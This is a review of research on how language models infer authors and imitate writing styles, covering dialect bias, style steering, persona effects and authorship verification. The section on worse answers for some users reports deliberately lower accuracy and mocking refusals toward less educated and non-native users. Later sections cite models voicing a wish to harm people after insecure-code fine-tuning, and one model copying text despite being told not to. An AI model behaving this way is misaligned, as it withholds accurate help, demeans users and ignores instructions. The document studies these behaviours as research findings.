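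Later tests still find dialect bias in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model rate the same pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The gap between dialects was wider when a model rated both tweets together than when it rated each alone. This matters for uses such as ranking job applicants, though comparing any two texts may exaggerate their differences. Naming the dialect widened the gap further, unlike in Hofmann and colleagues' experiments.

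Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it rated them side by side. Their prompts asked about the content of the tweet, not its author, so a low score for "sophistication" may partly reflect informal prose, though that explanation is less plausible for "intelligence".

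The effect extends beyond American dialects. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language*, tested models' housing-related judgements using two American varieties of English, as well as standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found bias related to both race and the variety's prestige.

Dialect can also affect how likely a model is to write a given phrase. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room". Over the whole test, all six gave higher probability to the standard English versions, though a good predictor should expect a writer to keep using the same dialect. Spelling may explain part of the difference, since "Imma" has several variants that split the probability.

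### Worse answers for some users

Perez and colleagues found that models could endorse misconceptions when a user seemed less educated, a tendency known as sandbagging. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) later extended the test in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B a set of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams, and put a short biography of the user before each question.

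On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no biography. Results on the science questions were more mixed, and GPT-4's small drop for less educated users was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Claude also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language. In one case, it told the user that the terminology seemed outside "your life experiences in your small village". Claude gave other users the right answers, so it was withholding information it had.

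Language models wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers accept that these were caricatures. Some of Claude's refusals were in broken English, so the model may instead have taken the biography as a character to play and answered as that character might. A real user with imperfect English doesn't include a description of village life with each question, so the figures can't be applied to someone like the writer on the ward.

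*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested the effects of stated identity and dialect separately. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 completed sentences taken from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some users said they were Black, White or Singaporean, while others wrote the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. When users said they were Black, the models refused more often and their answers were less like the Wikipedia text. When users wrote in dialect, the models refused less often and their answers were closer to the Wikipedia text, but more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion.

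Models therefore don't always give worse answers to people who write in a dialect, even though they can judge those people more harshly. This result comes from one fixed instruction per dialect. The African American English version began "Yo, I'ma need some help", so the models may have reacted to that phrase. Resemblance to Wikipedia is also only a rough measure of quality.

### Adapting to a person or to a stereotype

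A model should sometimes answer people differently. When it explains gravity to a nine-year-old, it should leave out the equations and talk about dropping a ball, because the child's age is good evidence of what they can follow. It is stereotyping when the model uses a person's group to guess at something that varies widely within that group, or to change something that should be the same for everyone, such as accuracy. A simpler explanation for the child still shouldn't say that heavy objects always fall faster.

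An experiment can tell these apart by varying the cue and the person's stated need separately. For the message from the ward, researchers could keep or correct the missing articles, and add a request for either plain words or the technical terms. Here are some invented results, showing the American school grade needed to read each reply:

| | Asks for plain words | Asks for technical terms |
|---|---|---|
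| Articles missing | 6 | 9 |
| Articles corrected | 6 | 12 |

Both writers get the same reply when they ask for plain words. When they ask for technical terms, the writer who leaves out articles gets a simpler reply than the other. The second column therefore shows that the model gives the cue more weight than the request, whereas from the first column alone it would seem to be adapting well. Neplenbroek and colleagues' conversations with conflicting interests use the same logic, except that the user states an identity instead of a need.

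Researchers should also score facts separately from style. A shorter answer about flights to Hawaii could suit the person asking, but counting false statements would show whether it wrongly claimed that no direct flights exist. Researchers should count omissions separately too, because an accurate, readable reply can still leave out the option the person would have chosen.

Whether people welcome a guess based on their group also depends on the question. The man who kept getting dress recommendations from the model would have been happy with stereotypical menswear, while another participant in the same study asked why the model hadn't recommended hiking after she said she was a girl. People from the group should therefore judge the replies, without knowing which version of the message produced each one.

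## How does a model settle on a voice when it writes?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, so its average over possible authors also shapes the text it writes. If a base model continues the message from the ward, the missing articles make it more likely to leave out the next article, and each omission is further evidence of a second-language writer. If it happens to include a few articles, that evidence weakens and the voice may drift towards standard English.

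Chess is a clear example because players have numerical ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small transformer to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million online games. The training data included neither the rules nor the players' ratings. A probe on the model's activations could still distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights.

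Karvonen then had the model play against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, starting each game with 20 random moves. The model won 16.7% of these games. When he steered its activations in the direction that separates strong players from weak ones, it won 43.2%, so it had been playing below its ability. He suggests that the random moves looked like weak play, and that the model continued as a weak player would. From the normal starting position, steering raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Reading the skill probe just after the random moves would test his explanation more directly.

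Prose may work the same way. A base model that continues a clumsy essay may write clumsily, even if it can write well.

### Six ways to ask for one paragraph

Suppose the student on the ward wants a paragraph about a patient who refused his tablets, in their own voice. Here are six ways to set that voice:

| Route | What it gives the model | What the model has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sample | the start of this reflection | which features of a short passage are habits |
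| Several samples | habits that recur across subjects | which of those habits suit a reflection |
| Naming the author | whatever the model has learned about that name | almost everything, if the author is unknown |
| Describing the author's demographics | the groups the author belongs to | how this person differs from others in those groups |
| Fine-tuning on the author's texts | many examples of the author's writing | which shared features belong to the voice and which to the subject |
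| Steering with a style vector | the average difference between the author's texts and neutral ones | when the author would depart from that average |

Samples, names and descriptions go into the prompt, so they affect the model's activations only as input text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of texts, changes the model's weights. A style vector changes the activations directly, without changing the prompt or the weights.

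*Catch Me If You Can?* used prompts that gave the model different amounts of information about the author's voice. The barest one gave a summary of the content, a genre and a length, so the model had to guess the whole voice. The standard prompt added five samples by the author. Another version also supplied the opening of the real text, up to 50 words, for the model to continue. An opening can show things that samples on other subjects don't, such as whether the student would begin with the patient or with their own feelings.

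Several samples help a model distinguish habits from accidents. One missing "the" could be a typing error, but missing articles in five essays by the same student are a habit. The samples can still mislead the model if, for instance, a friend corrected the English in the essays before the student handed them in.

A name helps only if the model has learned to connect it with an author's texts or with descriptions of them. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's responses in German. The model could infer much less from an unpublished student's name. "Agnieszka" might suggest only demographic details, such as that the writer is a Polish woman.

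A fuller description, such as "a Polish nurse in her thirties", still doesn't specify sentence length, humour or opinions. The model has to fill these in from its associations with Polish nurses, some of which come from text written about them rather than by them.

### Steering towards one writer's style

To build a style vector for one person, *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) compares each of their texts with a style-neutral version that answers the same request. In its simplest form, the vector is

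s = average of [h(x, y) − h(x, ŷ)]

where x is a request, y is what the person wrote, ŷ is the neutral version, and h is the list of activations at the last token. The neutral version, like the bland rewrites that Miralles-González and colleagues used to identify authors, supplies the content without the style, so subtracting its activations should leave mostly the style. The researcher then steers the model with a multiple of s.

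A person may write one way to a friend and another way to a supervisor, and a single average can't capture both. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) therefore combines a global vector for stable habits with local vectors that the system retrieves to suit the context.

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, compared steering with several other routes. Each method had to rewrite a text in the style of a sample by another author without changing what the text said. Their own method built separate vectors for figurative language, tone, perspective and structure, then combined them in a way that reduced conflicts between them. These are the results for Reddit posts, with Llama 3.2 3B as the model for every method except TinyStyler, a separate model that other researchers had trained for this task:

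| Method | Style match, LUAR | Style match, StyleCAV | Meaning kept | Overlap with the sample | Length relative to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample in the prompt | 0.849 | 0.833 | 0.293 | 0.591 | 23.5 |
| Aspects of style in words | 0.654 | 0.558 | 0.597 | 0.111 | 13.7 |
| One steering vector | 0.626 | 0.552 | 0.712 | 0.065 | 2.6 |
| Combined steering vectors | 0.656 | 0.676 | 0.681 | 0.039 | 0.9 |
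| TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.735 | 0.068 | 4.4 |

LUAR and StyleCAV are programs that measure how similar two texts are in style. Putting a writing sample in the prompt produced the best style scores, but mainly because the model copied the sample's wording. The model also lost most of the meaning of the text it was supposed to rewrite.

Steering with the combined vectors scored well above a description in words on StyleCAV but only 0.002 above it on LUAR. Steering also kept the text close to its original length, whereas the description made it almost 14 times as long.

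In a separate comparison, this time on the model Qwen3-4B, human readers preferred text steered with the combined vectors to TinyStyler's in 114 of the 185 judgements that weren't ties (61.6%). TinyStyler's outputs were over four times as long as the originals, which may have put some readers off, so the preference is weak evidence that steering came closer to the author's voice.

The vectors for different aspects of style partly overlapped. To make them, Tran and colleagues had a language model rewrite the sample with one aspect reversed, such as literal language in place of figurative. According to GPT-4.1, vocabulary changed the most in 98.5% of the rewrites meant to change it, but structure changed the most in only 25.5% of those meant to change structure. Stronger steering raised the style score up to a point, beyond which the meaning deteriorated sharply.

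### Imitating a source's reliability

A voice includes what a writer knows and gets wrong, so a model that imitates an unreliable source well should repeat its errors. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) asked in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* whether a model infers how reliable a source is and then matches that reliability. They proposed that reliable sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, which let a model group them into what they called a truthful persona.

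Joshi and colleagues' first experiment used Alpaca, an early open assistant, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. A probe on Alpaca's activations while it read a question predicted whether its answer would be truthful, with an F1 of about 65 out of 100. If 39% of the answers were truthful, as in a later test, random guessing would score about 51. The probe therefore did better than chance, though they suggest that it picked up the question's style or its false assumptions.

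They then fine-tuned Alpaca on either truthful or untruthful answers and tested it on questions about unrelated facts.

| Training | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA | Truthful answers, another set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 54% |
| Truthful answers | 74% | 59% |
| Untruthful answers | 10% | 31% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions did not make Alpaca more truthful, so practice at answering questions can't explain the rise to 74%. A simpler habit of answering "no" might explain part of it, because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On the other set of misconceptions, the gain from truthful training was within the margin of error, although the fall after untruthful training was clear.

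In a third experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training small transformers on equations with invented arithmetic symbols. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation began with a label for the "agent" that had produced it. In one version of the training data, some agents were reliable on every symbol and others were unreliable on every symbol. In the other version, each agent was reliable on a different mix of symbols. The researchers then tested the models on equations in which an agent used a symbol it had not used in the training data.

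When the data contained consistently reliable and unreliable groups, the model extended an agent's reliability to the new symbol. Without such groups, it showed no clear pattern and even gave false answers for the most reliable agent tested. That agent most resembled one that used the new symbol's false meaning.

Probes found both the true and the false answer in the activations, whichever agent the model was imitating. This suggests that the model computed both answers and wrote the one that fit the agent, even when that answer was wrong. But the labels made it easy to tell the agents apart, whereas in ordinary text a model has to work out the source from the writing.

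Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested the effect of naming a source. For the first 90% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's pre-training, they put the web address of each document's site before its text. They then asked the model questions that require common sense. It answered 54.7% correctly with no address in the prompt, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

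The model had to learn what the addresses meant. In another test, adding addresses invented to suit each of ten tasks raised this model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, while an ordinary model's score barely changed, from 55.7 to 55.8. These gaps are small, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. Wikipedia's address made the ordinary model's text less toxic too, so that model had still learned something about well-known sources.

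### What narrow training suggests about the author

Fine-tuning can change a voice far beyond the subject of the training texts. Marks and colleagues describe a December 2025 result from Betley and colleagues, in which training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to state that the United States has 38 states. A person who uses those names is more likely to have lived in the nineteenth century, when the country had 38 states.

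Marks and colleagues explain such results by asking what sort of character would give the response in the training example. If a model learns to give response y to prompt x, its belief about the character c should change roughly as

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c | x) × P(y | c, x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the character is modern, and that a nineteenth-century writer is 1,000 times as likely to use a particular old bird name. One example makes the two about equally likely. A second, independent example brings the odds to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the nineteenth century. A narrow set of texts can therefore be strong evidence about the author.

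Real fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't fully support treating it strictly as this kind of update. They claim more broadly that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

In some experiments, models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. One explanation is that a programmer who secretly adds security flaws is more likely to be malicious, so the training examples are evidence for a malicious character. When researchers used the same code but changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the broader change did not appear. This fits the explanation, because a helpful programmer might also write insecure code on request.

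Fine-tuning on the student's essays carries a similar risk. If the essays came from a course ten years ago, the model might learn to leave out articles, but it might also start giving medical advice from that time. Stating the date and purpose of each essay in the training prompts could help, though the insecure-code experiments don't test this for writing style.

### The default assistant voice

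A base model given a student's essays may write the next paragraph as the student. A model post-trained on the assistant's replies starts with a strong prior that the assistant is writing, so its version may read like the assistant imitating the student.

A model's default voice differs measurably from human writing. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes an experiment in which models continued 500-word passages written by people. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, used present participial clauses ("leaving the room, she...") two to five times as often as people did. GPT-4o used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Llama's base models imitated the human text better than its instruction-tuned models did.

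*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall in English. On some texts, an instruction-tuned model failed completely, and its outputs had similar stylistic scores instead of varying with the originals. The default voice still differs between models and genres, and *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) concludes that there is no single "AI language".

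*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models use less varied grammar and vocabulary than human news writers or earlier base models. Since the tuned models were also newer, post-training may not be the only cause. All the models named in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may have different habits.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default voice inside three open models. They had each model answer the same 240 questions normally and in up to 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard. They then calculated

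assistant axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations in the other roles

Without steering, the models often kept their identity as an AI when given a role. When Qwen 3 32B was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that it was a language model from Alibaba. After the researchers steered it away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering could produce mystical or theatrical prose, so moving away from the default isn't enough to produce the voice someone wants.

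Steering base models towards the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to continue "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant inherits much of its character from helpful people in the pre-training text and acquires other features, such as being an AI, later. This supports the idea that post-training selects and refines a character the model could already simulate.

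Requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved a model away from its default, while requests for editing and refinement kept it there. How far a model was from its default depended mostly on the latest message. So if a student asks a model to write in the student's own voice and then keeps asking for small corrections over a long session, the assistant's voice may return. In the simulated writing conversations, the models moved only slightly from the default on average.

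The assistant's preferences can affect even what the model writes as someone else. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants, it favoured whichever result led to the task the assistant preferred, while its base model usually gave both results about equal probability.

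The default voice can also disappear outside a dialogue format. When given "Please write me a poem about cats" as plain text, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as part of a computer file instead of writing a poem.

### Does the model need to represent an author?

A model might not need to represent authors or characters to settle on a voice. It might only have learned which words, constructions and claims tend to occur together, as "whilst" and "colour" do.

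The copying that Tran and colleagues found fits this view, since a model can match a sample's style by repeating its phrases. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026), all sixteen models used wording closer to the previous speaker's than people did when replying to the same turn. But the tuned models' sentence structures also overlapped more with unrelated text, so copying doesn't explain all of the resemblance. Some of it may come from a general preference for common structures, which doesn't require a representation of an author either.

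The bird-name result is harder to explain by copying, because the training examples didn't include the number of states. A more general association could still explain it. Old bird names and old facts both appear in nineteenth-century documents, so the model could have learned to produce text from that period without representing a person who lived then.

The insecure-code experiments test the two views more closely because they used the same code and changed only the request. If the code were linked to malicious text, it should have had the same effect with either request. But the model might have just learned to write insecure code when asked, a rule that doesn't involve a character.

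The arithmetic experiment shows that a model can group sources and use the group to predict something new about one of them, which takes more than remembering the answers each source gave. In the chess experiment, changing the model's internal estimate of skill changed how well it played. Neither model learned from ordinary prose, but there is similar evidence for GPT-4o. Marks and colleagues report that one feature in its activations controlled how strongly it showed the misalignment that follows narrow training. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

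Style vectors are weaker evidence on this question. They show that a direction in the activations can change how a model writes, but it might represent short sentences and slang rather than a person who uses them. Tran and colleagues also warn that the component their vectors share may partly reflect the language model that wrote the contrasting versions.

Some outputs don't read like the work of any plausible author. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions. They think the model was still trying to simulate a consistent character and failed, but a shallow habit of starting such answers with "No" explains the first word just as well.

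The message from the ward suggests a way to distinguish the two views in ordinary writing. Researchers could remove every "a" and "the" from a native speaker's message and tell a base model that a faulty program deleted them. If the model uses this explanation to infer the author, its continuation should lack articles but contain no other errors typical of learners, such as "explain me". If it mainly associates missing articles with learners' English, those other errors should also appear.

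## How closely can a model imitate a particular author?

Given a few samples of someone's writing, most models produce text that authorship software doesn't identify as that person's. Yet when researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on well-known authors' complete works, most readers found its imitations closer to the originals than imitations by trained writers. These findings are compatible because the studies differed greatly in how much text the models received, and also in how the results were judged.

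### Four ways to judge an imitation

If a model writes a reflection in the voice of the student on the ward, an authorship classifier can check the imitation by attribution or by verification. In verification, the classifier decides whether the reflection and one of the student's essays have the same author.

A style embedding turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts by the same person. The usual measure of how far apart two texts lie is the cosine distance

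d(u, v) = 1 − u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u and v are the two lists and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction.

People can judge the text too. Readers who know the student's writing, such as a sister or a tutor, can say whether it convinces them, and any reader can say which of two texts they prefer. All four yardsticks can mislead:

| Yardstick | Why a poor imitation might pass | Why a good one might fail |
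|---|---|---|
| Authorship classifier | it covers the student's usual subjects | it covers a subject new to the student |
| Distance in a style embedding | it repeats sentences from the samples | the student's own texts vary a lot |
| Readers who know the author | it uses a favourite phrase | it mentions something that never happened |
| Readers' preference | it is better written than the student's work | it keeps the student's mistakes |

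Some studies also use an AI detector, which estimates whether a machine wrote the text. This doesn't measure how closely the text matches a particular author's writing, since an essay by a student's supervisor would pass as human without sounding like the student.

### Everyday authors

*Catch Me If You Can?* tested imitations of 400 ordinary writers with classifiers, style profiles and a detector. It did not use human readers. Six models, all from 2025 or earlier, wrote each text from a summary and five samples. The table gives averages for three of them (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick) on a subset of the texts. The figures in brackets are for the writers' own texts.

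| Genre | Verifier accepts it | Right author among the top five | Closer to the author's style profile than to others' | Detector calls it human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 96% | 90% (95%) | 60% (69%) | 9% |
| Emails | 95% | 69% (80%) | 72% (79%) | 37% |
| Forums | 68% | 35% (90%) | 72% (74%) | 11% |
| Blogs | 19% | 44% (96%) | 83% (82%) | 9% |

The blog imitations matched the bloggers' style profiles as often as the bloggers' real posts did, but the verifier accepted only 19% of the imitations. The style profile, which counts features such as word categories and punctuation, is probably the more lenient test. A classifier using the same features picked the right blogger out of 100 for only 34% of real posts. The 83% figure therefore presumably comes from comparing the target with other bloggers one at a time, where guessing would score 50%.

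The high scores for news come more from subject than from style. The verifier accepted 94% of Gemini's news articles even when the model had seen no samples, compared with 97% when it had seen five. Journalists often cover a particular field, and the summary already gave the model the subject. Samples made more difference elsewhere, raising the share of Gemini's texts with the right author in the top five from 29% to 60% for emails and from 20% to 44% for blogs.

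Giving the models ten samples instead of two changed little. Choosing samples on the same topic as the target text made the results worse: for emails, the share with the right author in the top five fell from 69% to 36%. The researchers suggest that such samples show less of the author's range. When they supplied the opening of the real blog post, the detector classified 22% of the continuations as human, up from 9%, but the verifier accepted 15%, down from 19%.

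### Newer models and copied sentences

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models available in January 2026. Each model received three Amazon reviews by one person and wrote a review of a different kind of product in that person's style.

To set a pass mark, the researchers first measured distances between real reviews with LUAR, which Tran and colleagues also used. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average and two by different people 0.37, and a threshold of 0.265 separated the two kinds of pair best. An imitation passed if it was closer than that to the reviews the model had seen. These are the results with a simple prompt:

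| Model | Average distance | Passed | Sentences copied exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 | 29% | 743 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2% | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 | 3% | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.47 | 0% | 13 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 | 0% | 34 |

Every model except Gemini wrote reviews that were further from the target author, on average, than a review by some other customer would be.

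Gemini led, but it copied heavily. It wrote 200 reviews with this prompt and copied nearly four whole sentences per review. The researchers also compared three reviews by each of the 100 authors with three others by the same author, and found only 58 identical sentences in total. Gemini also reused sentences with light edits. One reviewer had asked why they hadn't thought of a brand before buying "the Proctor-Silex", and Gemini changed the product name to "the off-brand torture device". A more detailed prompt told the models not to copy, but Gemini still copied 690 sentences, and its pass rate rose to 36%. Tran and colleagues' models also scored well on style when they copied the sample.

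The easiest authors to imitate were those whose own reviews most resembled one another. An unusual style did not reliably make an author easier or harder to imitate. Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 most consistent writers from a pool of 2,144, so the pass rates would probably be lower for typical reviewers. The tests also predate the current generation of models.

### Tests from forensic linguistics

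When the authorship of a text matters in court, a forensic linguist may report how strongly the evidence supports one explanation over another. If a verification program gives a pair of texts a similarity score s, the log-likelihood ratio is

LLR = log [P(s | same author) / P(s | different authors)]

A positive value is evidence that the texts have the same author, and a negative value is evidence that they don't. If an imitation gets a positive value, the program has misclassified it as the author's own writing.

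Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, applied this measure to emails, text messages and tweets. They had GPT-4o rewrite one person's text in the style of many others, using four kinds of prompt. The simplest was a single sentence, and another had the model first write a checklist of the target author's habits. Six established verification methods rejected the imitations, and some did so more accurately than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini attribute this partly to GPT-4o's more varied and less predictable vocabulary.

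This test is demanding in one respect, because GPT-4o started from another person's text and may have kept some of that person's phrasing. GPT-4o is also an old model. But most of the newer models Gupta and Ishihara tested had the same problem, even though they wrote their reviews from scratch.

### Famous authors and fine-tuning

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with human imitators. The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing for excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all received the same instructions, which consisted of 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of what to write. For 30 living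 authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works.

Readers compared a human excerpt with a model's, without knowing which was which. In one task, they chose the better-written excerpt. In the other, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 other people with college degrees. The table shows how often they chose the model's excerpt.

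| Readers | Model | Closer in style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | prompted | 29% | 27% |
| Trained writers | fine-tuned | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | prompted | 51% | 57% |
| General readers | fine-tuned | 80% | 70% |

The main published results are odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger. An odds ratio here divides the odds of choosing the model by the odds of choosing the human. If readers choose the model with probability p, then

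odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The trained writers' odds ratio for the style of the fine-tuned models was 8.16, which corresponds to them choosing the model 74% of the time, or odds of just under 3 to 1. The study gives the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and those for the prompted models can be calculated with the formula.

General readers thought the prompted models wrote better than the human imitators, but no more like the author. So readers' preference for a text is poor evidence that it imitates the author well. These readers also hardly agreed with one another about the prompted excerpts. Their agreement was about 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 for the trained writers' judgements of style.

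The fine-tuned models don't seem to have won by copying, since their excerpts shared little wording with the authors' original passages. The excerpts also lacked the usual signs of machine writing. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged only 3% of them, compared with 97% of the prompted excerpts.

None of this shows that a fine-tuned model could pass as Han Kang. The readers chose between two imitations and never had to say whether the real author could have written either. The comparison also favoured the fine-tuned models, which had trained on the author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 excerpts plus whatever they had read before. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt, so the result for any single author may depend on one good passage.

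### What separates success from failure?

Trained writers preferred the human imitators' style to the prompted models' about 71% of the time, even though the models had probably seen a lot of writing by and about the novelists in pre-training. Fame alone therefore doesn't explain why imitation worked for the novelists and failed for the bloggers.

Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025), in *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, compared models' imitations of authors of different prominence: American presidents, active users of the question site Quora, and ordinary essay writers. Sometimes they told the models facts about the author, such as a name or field of study. They concluded that these facts help imitation most when the author is well known, but their figures support this only weakly. Averaged over four models, the facts raised the rate at which a verifier linked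 the imitations to the right author by 5.5 percentage points for presidents, about 3 for Quora users and about 4 for essay writers.

The amount of text may matter, but these studies tested only the two ends of the range. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, ten samples worked little better than two, but ten of its blog posts total only about 3,000 words. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between the size of an author's complete works and readers' verdicts, but their costs imply that even the smallest set was around 900,000 tokens, if training went through it once. Most people who want a model to write in their voice have an amount of text between these two.

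The evidence for fine-tuning is stronger. Readers were more likely to prefer the model's style with fine-tuning than with prompting for 29 of the 30 authors, and the median gain was 34 percentage points. However, the fine-tuned models also had far more of each author's text than the prompted ones. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on only the 20 excerpts would show how much of the gain comes from fine-tuning itself.

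Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the two studies measured imitation. Both used the detector GPTZero, and those results agree about prompted models. It flagged as AI-written 91% of the prompted literary excerpts, and at least 83% of GPT-4o's imitations of everyday authors in every genre. An authorship verifier could also check the fine-tuned excerpts. If it rejected them, the models would have beaten the human imitators without matching the author.

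### Taking the style out of the samples

In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, Arefin and Hammad (2026) changed the writing samples to see how much an imitation depends on the samples' style. Claude Sonnet 4 reworded a tweet for each of 250 Twitter users, guided by the user's earlier tweets. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether Claude's version or the real tweet suited the user better, and on average they chose Claude's version 49.7% of the time.

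The researchers then had Claude rewrite each user's earlier tweets in formal prose, with fewer personal details and cultural references. According to the two judges, 94.8% of these rewritten histories kept their meaning. But when Claude used them as its guide, the judges chose its version of the tweet only 13.0% of the time.

The 49.7% is weaker evidence of a convincing imitation than it seems, because judges choosing at random would produce about the same figure. The two judges agreed on only 53% of the tweets, and given how often each chose Claude, they would have agreed on 49% by chance. They could at least detect poor imitations, since they chose versions by FLAN-T5, a much smaller model, only 24% of the time. In a small check with 15 postgraduate students, five preferred Claude's text to the real one when Claude had used the original history, and none did when it had used the neutral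 history.

Lost slang can't explain the whole drop to 13%, because the rewriting also removed details such as mentions of television programmes and family circumstances. The neutral history may also have misled Claude by giving it a formal style to copy. A third condition with no history would show how much of the drop came from losing the user's style and how much from copying the wrong one.

Arefin and Hammad conclude that the same features make a text sound like its author and make the author identifiable. This is plausible, but they measured privacy by checking the histories for sensitive features, not by trying to identify anyone from them. Even if the features are the same, identifying an author may take far fewer of them than imitating one.

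### Does recognising an author mean being able to write like one?

A model that can recognise an author can't necessarily write like them, because a few telling cues can be enough for recognition, even if the model ignores the rest of the text. Suppose a writer has three unusual habits, each ten times as common in their texts as in other people's. If the habits are independent, finding all three in a text multiplies the odds that this writer wrote it by 1,000.

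Suppose a model imitates the writer and gets all three habits right, but also uses four expressions that the writer uses only a twentieth as often as other people do. Each expression divides the odds by 20, so they fall from 1,000 to 1,000 / 20⁴, or 1/160, and the text now looks like someone else's work. An imitator has to reproduce the author's habits and also avoid expressions the author rarely uses.

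Zeng and Nini describe a real case from forensic linguistics that shows how this can happen. After Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie, he sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Linguists could still tell his emails from hers because he used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

Probability theory suggests another reason for the gap. Let p_A(t) be the true probability that author A would write text t, and q_A(t) the model's estimate. Suppose that the model makes the same kind of error e(t) for every author, such as overrating certain phrases:

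q_A(t) ∝ p_A(t) × e(t)

To choose between authors A and B, the model compares q_A(t) with q_B(t). The same error appears in both, so it cancels apart from a constant, and the model can choose correctly. But when the model writes as A, it draws its words from q_A, so phrases given too much probability end up in the text. This is why Stropkay and colleagues' small GPT-2 models could identify authors by comparing losses, even if none of them could have written a convincing Austen chapter. In practice the errors will differ somewhat between authors, so they will only partly cancel.

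Gupta and Ishihara's results fit this explanation. For most models, the imitations of all 100 reviewers lay in regions of the style embedding largely separate from the human reviews, so a model's own habits seem to have affected the text more than the differences between the people it was imitating.

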